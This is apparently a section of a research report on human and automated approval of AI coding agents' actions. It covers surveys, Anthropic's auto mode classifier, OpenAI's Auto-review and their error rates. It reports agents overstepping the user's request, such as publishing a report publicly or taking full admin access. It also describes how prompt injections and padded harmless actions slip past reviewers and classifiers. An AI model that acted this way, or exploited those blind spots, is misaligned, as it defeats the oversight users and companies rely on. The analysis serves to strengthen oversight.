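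Developers at the keyboard don't always review an agent's actions closely either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Autonomy also varied more between developers than between development activities, so how much an agent does alone may depend more on the developer than on the work. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the figures don't represent all developers.

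The same study's pilot sessions suggest that the vocabulary itself is an obstacle. Wu and colleagues first asked participants to place their agents on the five-level scale from the Knight Institute work that IMDA cites, which is based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Participants found the options hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plainer scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot sessions involved only three people, but organisations that set approval rules by level may have the same problem.

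### Two firms, one text

Two firms can follow IMDA's framework faithfully and still give their agents opposite rules. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to change a delivery address. If the shop treats all personal information as sensitive, the change is an edit to sensitive data and an employee has to approve it. If it counts only card numbers and passwords as sensitive, the agent can make the change without approval. IMDA's examples fit the first definition better, but the framework lets each organisation set its own checkpoints.

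Firms could also apply the Dayos case study differently. Dayos automates "access requests" but keeps its agent away from "permission modifications". An employee's request to open the finance team's shared folder fits both categories, because granting it modifies a permission. One firm could treat it as an access request and let the agent grant it without an engineer, while another could treat it as a permission modification and forbid the agent from handling it. The case study doesn't define the boundary between the two, so a firm that copies the tiers would do better to list the folders and roles an agent may grant.

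Two sample settings on Tencent's page on permission rules would treat the deletion of a shared git branch in opposite ways. A sample for minimal trust allows only two commands, which test and check code, to run without a prompt, so an agent would have to ask before deleting the branch. In another sample, a developer loosens a team's shared rules to allow every command that begins with "git". The team's rules block file-removal commands and direct edits to git's own folder, but not the git command that deletes a branch from the shared copy, so the deletion would run without a prompt.

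Tencent presents the samples as options for different situations, so neither is a mistake. They show why a company can't describe its approval rules just by naming the product it uses. An auditor would need the settings file, including any personal settings developers have added.

### Independent comparisons

Staufer and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of products. They recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They did not test how the agents behave. Seven of them each recorded certain kinds of fact across all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

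Approval rules differed by type of product. Three command-line agents required confirmation for operations such as file edits and commands. Four agents that the study classifies as browser agents required it only for riskier steps such as logging in and paying. Five agents offered a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions as they happen.

Three products that the study examined more closely differ widely in when they require approval. ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval at checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, works on its own once the user has started a task. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. All three may have changed since the study, which would also have missed any undocumented approval steps.

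In an earlier review of 21 products, Wang and colleagues looked more closely at how approval prompts work. Like the index, their review describes what each product does but doesn't check the same set of actions across all of them.

Comparisons of official guidance are less detailed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares IMDA's four triggers with a draft from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, a Chinese report on safety standards for agents and Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It identifies a shared problem of making human control meaningful in practice as agents gain autonomy. Documents that share this problem could still have opposite rules on whether a $30 refund needs approval.

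None of these comparisons measures consistency directly. Researchers could do so by having several people independently apply every text to the same list of actions. If people disagreed about how one text applied, its wording would be too loose. If they agreed on each text but reached different answers for different texts, the publishers would be recommending different rules. A single set of marks, like those in the table above, can't distinguish loose wording from a real difference in rules.

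## How well people judge the actions they approve

All the guidance on which actions should wait for approval assumes the approver will notice a bad one. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tested that assumption in 2026 and found that people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In some independent studies, people did much better but still missed many bad actions. How well people do seems to depend on how many requests they get and what each request shows.

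### Anthropic's experiment

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

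Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to the action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length.

According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands in total, so the classifier must also have blocked 137 of those (143 − 6). That leaves 110 commands that neither stopped (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

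| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

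### How far the result carries

The testers weren't working on their own code or on real projects, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look harder at a command that deletes it. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the experiment can't show which effect was larger.

Fatigue explains only part of the result. Even early in a session, before testers had answered enough prompts to get tired of them, about 83% approved the dangerous command. Fatigue may not fully explain the later decline either. People who rush through prompts reach the fiftieth sooner, so the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random.

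The experiment also leaves out false blocks, which are harmless commands that the reviewer stops. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command, so a catch rate means little without the false-block rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier stopped 0.4% of harmless actions in employees' work, so the classifier's 89% catch rate is unlikely to come from indiscriminate blocking. Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for the testers.

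Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to support its decision to make auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe. But he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about prompt injection. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real cases of agents overstepping. These objections mostly concern the classifier and give less reason to doubt that the testers did badly.

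Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment but doesn't confirm it, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The software may also flag different kinds of session in each mode.

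Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if users review those changes far more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%, according to Anthropic. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

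People who approve 97% of requests may still be paying attention, because most of the requests may be harmless. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. Someone who refused 30 commands at random would approve only 97%, but would probably miss all five dangerous ones. To measure attention, a company needs commands it already knows are dangerous, so Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its usage data.

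The higher rejection rate for plans probably reflects closer reading, because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while the user is still thinking about the task. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a smaller change or a different method. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they step in because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

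The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans that users would catch. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Recording that difference would also make rejection rates easier to interpret. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user may have approved the last ten commands out of fatigue.

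### What an approval is worth

A review is worth its cost when:

probability of harm × chance the person catches it × loss > cost of review

The earlier thresholds for refunds and transfers were calculated as if the reviewer catches every error. A realistic catch rate can change whether a review is worth its cost. The figures below are invented, except the 14%, which is close to the testers' result. They are for an action with a 0.5% chance of causing a $2,000 loss and a review that costs $2 of someone's time.

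| | 14% catch rate | 80% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided by one review | $1.40 | $8.00 |
| Net value after the $2 cost | −$0.60 | $6.00 |
| Lowest probability of harm that justifies the review | 0.71% | 0.125% |

At 80% the review is clearly worthwhile, while at 14% the company would do better to skip it.

A poor reviewer can still be worth paying for when the potential loss is large. If the same action could cost the company $200,000, a $2 review with a 14% catch rate avoids $140 of expected loss. But that leaves $860 of expected loss per action, so the company still needs another safeguard.

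The probability of harm should be what remains after other controls have run. Suppose a classifier blocks 89% of the harmful cases in the $2,000 example, and a person then catches 5.2% of the rest, as in Anthropic's experiment. The person's review avoids about six cents of expected loss. A company that adds human approval to a good automated check should find out whether its reviewers catch the harmful actions the software misses.

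The formula also leaves out two costs. Reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions, which delays useful work, and each extra prompt can make people less careful with the others. Suppose a reviewer gets ten of the $2,000 requests a day and catches 80% of the harmful ones. Those reviews avoid $80 of expected loss and cost $20. The company then adds 90 prompts a day for trivial actions, each taking ten cents' worth of time and preventing almost nothing. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%, the original ten reviews avoid only $40, so the new prompts add $40 in expected losses to the $9 they cost in time.

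Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 coding-agent actions. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets worse with each one. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These results follow directly from the assumed decline, so they aren't evidence of how fast real people tire. The assumption that reviewers start out perfectly reliable is also generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

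Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. Against a system that sent 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. Against a system that sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. Asking for approval too often can therefore help an attacker as well as waste the reviewer's time.

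### Independent studies of approval

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. They caught the other 45%, more than three times the share caught in Anthropic's experiment.

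In Yan's experiment, people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. This may understate how much they noticed, because some of the seven were harmless and a participant could reasonably allow them.

Bad requests were common in both studies, at 50% and 39%, whereas Anthropic planted one per session. Reviewers look harder for a bad request when they have just seen one than when they have approved dozens of safe ones and expect the next to be safe too. The studies differ in other ways, so the rarity of bad requests can't explain the whole gap. But dangerous actions should be rare in production, so the lower figure is hard to dismiss. Sessions of 12 or 18 decisions are also too short to show how a reviewer's attention changes over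 a full working day.

People may do worse still when an attacker has compromised the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with help from an agent, where a hidden note in a résumé could bias the agent's recommendation. Across nine scenarios, only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Participants were completing tasks, not reviewing a series of approval requests, so the result doesn't measure how often people catch attacks at approval steps. But it suggests that people who rely on an agent's account of its work have trouble noticing when the agent misleads them.

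In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These correlations in self-reported answers don't show that learning about an incident makes anyone careless, but they give a company little reason to expect that a warning about past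 incidents will fix its approval process.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both. The reports cover only incidents, so they can't show how often approval prevented one.

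### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue builds up as people answer more prompts, but automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily, can affect even their first answer. This bias may be one reason most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command early in their sessions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing an agent's action often takes extra effort too, because the reviewer may have to explain the problem, wait for a new attempt or do the work by hand instead of approving with one click.

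The approver is often the agent's user, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to pursue their own goal with the agent while judging whether its steps are accurate and safe. Each approval prompt delays someone trying to finish a piece of software by the end of the day. A separate reviewer wouldn't have that conflict but would know less about the task.

### From approving to interrupting

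Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, they stepped in during about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and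 that people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Someone may interrupt because the agent is using the wrong file format, and the data don't show how many dangerous actions people stopped. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without approval. There are other possible explanations for the change over time. Users who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have been changing the settings to suit themselves, as Anthropic acknowledges in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

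Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers add other safeguards when they give agents more autonomy, and found none. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny when the agent asked for approval. Interrupting an agent can't prevent a payment or deletion that takes effect immediately.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

The simplest remedy is to stop asking about harmless actions. Anthropic's results support this indirectly, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. But cutting prompts doesn't always make people more careful with those that remain. In Yan's experiment, some participants decided in advance whether the agent should always proceed, ask or never proceed with categories of action such as spending money or deleting something. They answered 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for participants who were asked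 about every action. Yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the other group approved 40.3%.

Most of the rules participants set told the agent to ask, so they put off the decision and then usually approved the action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because the rules affected which actions participants saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause much fatigue. The result suggests that removing a few prompts from a short list won't help much, but removing hundreds might.

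*When Should Users Check?* (2025) used a model of how people find and repair an agent's mistakes to decide when the agent should ask for confirmation. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study measured convenience and speed, so it doesn't show whether the checks would stop a harmful action. It does show that a company can use fewer prompts without leaving all the checking until the end.

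Better explanations have the strongest direct evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval request, with 20 people using each.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
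| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Suppose a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks for approval to send it to the auditor. A short description makes this look harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient. A fuller description shows the reviewer that the file was built from the full invoices, alongside the user's original restriction. The reviewer still has to judge whether sending the file would break that restriction.

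Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that organising it around consequences helped is weaker. After adjustment, the version organised this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

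A more detailed approval request takes about twice as long to answer as a short one, which is reasonable for a few important actions but adds a lot of time across hundreds of small ones. The explanation also has to be accurate, so Hossain and colleagues build it from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. In one of the file-damage reports, the prompt showed only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A plain-English explanation of that command would help only if it also covered what the script does.

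### Written reasons and expert approvers

None of these studies tests the written justifications that IMDA recommends for high-risk actions. But the labelling experiment suggests that people correct fewer mistakes when correction takes effort, so requiring a reason only for refusals would probably produce more approvals. A company should ask for a reason for both approvals and refusals, or only for approvals. The question should also be specific, because "Which customer does this refund belong to, and how did you check?" is harder to answer without looking at the request than "Why did you approve this?"

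Li and colleagues found that warnings often increased users' trust in the agent. They recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and make the facts easy to check. A link to a disputed invoice, for example, would meet that standard better than a general message that AI can make mistakes.

Expert approvers can notice problems that others can't, but they don't always pay close attention. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the United States Military Academy. The public switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. The task didn't involve approving agents' actions, and the groups differ in more than training. In the study by Li and colleagues, technical experts were sometimes more likely than others to miss an attack, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention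 to what it produced.

How experts review an action may matter more than their title. Developers in Wu's survey who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without close review. Careful people may do both, but a diff also gives the approver something concrete to check. A company that sends database changes to an engineer for approval should therefore show the affected records and allow time during the working day to read them.

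### Checking the approvers

A company can measure whether its own approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a request, and checking the quality of a sample of their decisions. Many teams would first have to start keeping records, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing agent actions.

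Someone who approves a long database command in one second can't have read it, but a five-minute response time is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have studied the command carefully or been away from their desk. Rejection and edit rates are harder to interpret than response times because they also depend on how often the agent is wrong. A sudden fall in rejections could mean that the reviewers are tired or that the agent has improved. Companies also shouldn't set targets for these rates, since reviewers can meet a 5% rejection target by refusing harmless actions.

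Planting mistakes shows much more clearly how well reviewers judge requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends showing reviewers requests that look harmless but contain a material error, while software blocks the action whatever they decide. A payments team might see a familiar supplier's invoice with one digit of the account number changed. This is close to what Anthropic did, but each company tests its own staff, using its own screens and kinds of work.

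A single test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. Someone who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the company should combine results across a team before drawing conclusions. It should also compare results from early and late in a shift, because an average may not show a steep decline. The measured catch rate can then replace the invented one in the formula. If the team catches only 3 of 20 errors, the company shouldn't rely on the team's approvals until it has changed the requests or the workload and tested the reviewers again.

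## Automated review in place of a human approver

Some coding agents now send approval requests to a second AI model instead of a person. Anthropic launched this feature in Claude Code as auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April. The reviewing model doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped dangerous commands far more often than the human testers did. Its main weakness is in judging whether the user authorised an action.

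### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Some of the branches exist only on the developer's computer, while others are in the shared copy that colleagues use. To carry out the request, the agent proposes a series of actions, which auto mode handles according to their type, as Anthropic describes:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run at once. Actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules also run, but auto mode suspends very broad ones.
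- Edits to files inside the project folder run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to an action classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer.

The agent can therefore look through the project freely, but the command that deletes branches goes to the classifier. The classifier's fast first stage outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags the command, a second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage and skip this slower reasoning.

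Here the classifier should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the local branches. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets approval prompts again. According to Claude Code's documentation, approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

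A person gets involved only after repeated blocks, unless the agent asks for help sooner. Nobody reviews a dangerous action that the classifier allows. One exception is a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. In the terminal, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the results because they may contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly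 asked for.

This design has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

### What the classifier blocks

At launch, auto mode had more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting a project's shared history, deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside |
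| Weakening security | Turning off logs, installing keys that allow later access, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an outside project, searching for usable passwords, sending data to a service the user never named |
| Bypassing review or affecting others | Deploying to production, pushing code straight to the main branch, changing shared resources |

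Anthropic has since relaxed one of these rules. By November 2026, the agent could push to the main branch of the project it was working on, but the classifier still checks what it pushes and blocks it from merging a proposed change that no human has approved. A team whose main branch deploys automatically should add its own approval rule, because an ordinary push there can change the live system.

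The classifier never approves data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination without authorisation. Anthropic calls this a hard deny. Neither an exception in the settings nor a request from the user overrides it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Most other blocks are soft, which means an exception or a sufficiently specific request can override them.

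Organisations can add rules of both kinds, but a new list of hard denies removes the built-in rule against exfiltration if the administrator leaves out the marker that keeps the defaults. A developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft rules. For an absolute limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule that Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

Anthropic describes some of the actions that auto mode stopped when its own staff used it. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Both actions served the user's goal but went far beyond the request.

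### Published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the classifier did on three sets of actions, with the first stage alone and with both stages:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

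The reasoning stage cuts false blocks from about 850 per 10,000 harmless actions to 40, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. This tradeoff is reasonable for everyday coding, since developers might well switch the checks off if they blocked one harmless action in twelve. For its production systems, a company could instead send a person every action that the first stage flags and the reasoning stage clears.

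The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

Even a low false block rate adds up over a session. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 25 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. At Gusto, a business-software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier works, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure.

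Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

The default classifier has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the March figures describe an earlier version. The current error rates may be higher or lower.

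### Judging what the user authorised

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Permission is hard to judge when a developer says "clean up old branches", which clearly authorises some deletion but doesn't specify which branches count as old or whether shared ones are included. A classifier can correctly identify the deletion of shared branches as irreversible and still allow it because it treats "clean up" as consent to it.

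Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier sometimes misapplies this rule. It may interpret "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

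A human assistant could ask, "Do you mean the shared branches too?" Claude can also ask, but auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions but leaves the classifier more to infer.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) offers a useful standard for these cases. It defines the "effective mandate" as the scope that a reasonable user would believe they had authorised, and scores separately how far the agent exceeded it and how serious the unauthorised actions were. Deleting an unused scratch file may exceed the mandate without doing any harm, while deleting a colleague's unfinished work exceeds it and does a lot of harm.

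Agents overstep much less often when the request states clear limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, and tests agents with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they state what the user has consented to. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark of this kind with 500 scenarios. When researchers removed the statement of scope, the share of Claude Code runs with unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. That figure measures how often the agent oversteps, so it isn't comparable with the classifier's 17% miss rate.

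Under Claude Code's current rules, the user can clear a soft block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" would not clear the block, because the user hasn't named the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. The permission normally covers one action. To have the branches deleted, the developer would have to write something like "delete the shared branches old-menu and fix-login". A developer who writes that has in effect approved the exact action in advance, so a person has still made the decision.

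Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier enforces these until the user lifts them, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But in a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and drop the message that set the limit, so a deny rule is safer for important limits.

### The flagged sessions

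The best evidence on auto mode in real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session's severity from 0 (a reversible change on the user's own computer) to 10 (irreversible harm to the whole company).

Serious unrequested harm (level 7 or above) appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other level Anthropic tested.

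These are shares of flagged sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose the software flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions in each group.

If users kept manual approval for riskier work, the comparison would also make auto mode look safer than it is, but session length could bias it the other way. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, and the comparison understates how safe each action is.

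A model used as a grader may repeat the classifier's mistakes, because it also has to decide whether the user asked for the action, which is the judgement the classifier most often gets wrong. If the classifier allows the deletion of shared branches because it interprets "clean up" as permission, the grader may do the same and record the harm as requested. The session would then not count toward auto mode's 2.4%. The grader is less likely to repeat the mistake behind a harm in a manual session, which may have happened because a tired user clicked "approve". Human reviewers could check for this bias by grading a random sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which mode each session used.

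### Harm that the command doesn't show

A classifier can also miss harm because it doesn't have enough information. The command "make clean" normally removes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions in a project file. If those instructions contain a mistake, the command could delete the source code. Auto mode's classifier can check a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text is part of a tool call. But it doesn't receive the contents of files that existed before the session.

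In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several automated reviewers on 682 coding tasks that could cause harm. With no reviewer, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that damaged a protected file. Of these, 71.6% ended in harm without a reviewer and 62.7% under auto mode.

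In these tests, auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the figures aren't Anthropic's own error rates. But a better model would still lack the same information.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. A reviewing model then gets a short report of what the command did. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In one test, a command meant to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

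Caper reduced harm to 6.7% on the 682 tasks and 7.8% on the 102, and it blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the report of effects, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of those harmless tasks, so the improvement came from the added information. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues likewise judged requests better when they saw more of the facts. Caper's designers built one of the two test sets, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. The method also can't preview what happens after a payment or an email leaves the container.

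### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex does routine work in its sandbox without review. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides in place of the user whether Codex may go beyond the sandbox, for instance to reach the internet. According to the feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, this changes only who reviews a request and gives Codex no new permissions. Requests to control other apps through the screen still go to the user.

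*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times.

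The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

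The 90.3% doesn't show that Auto-review catches overreach better than auto mode, because OpenAI used artificial cases, while Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real ones, which may be harder. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This is a good measure of how rarely Auto-review obstructs work, but a weaker measure of its accuracy, because users approve dangerous requests too, and some of the rejections may have been correct.

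Auto-review's model receives more information than auto mode's classifier, including tool results and the agent's visible messages. It can also look up missing facts, so it could check whether job abc123 belongs to the user. But it may read the same hidden instructions that misled the agent, which is why AWS advises against letting such a model make the final decision.

Codex also stops after three rejections in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A user can override a rejection, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it. OpenAI cautions that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In testing, people and automated attacks misled it into approving some commands, and it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions.

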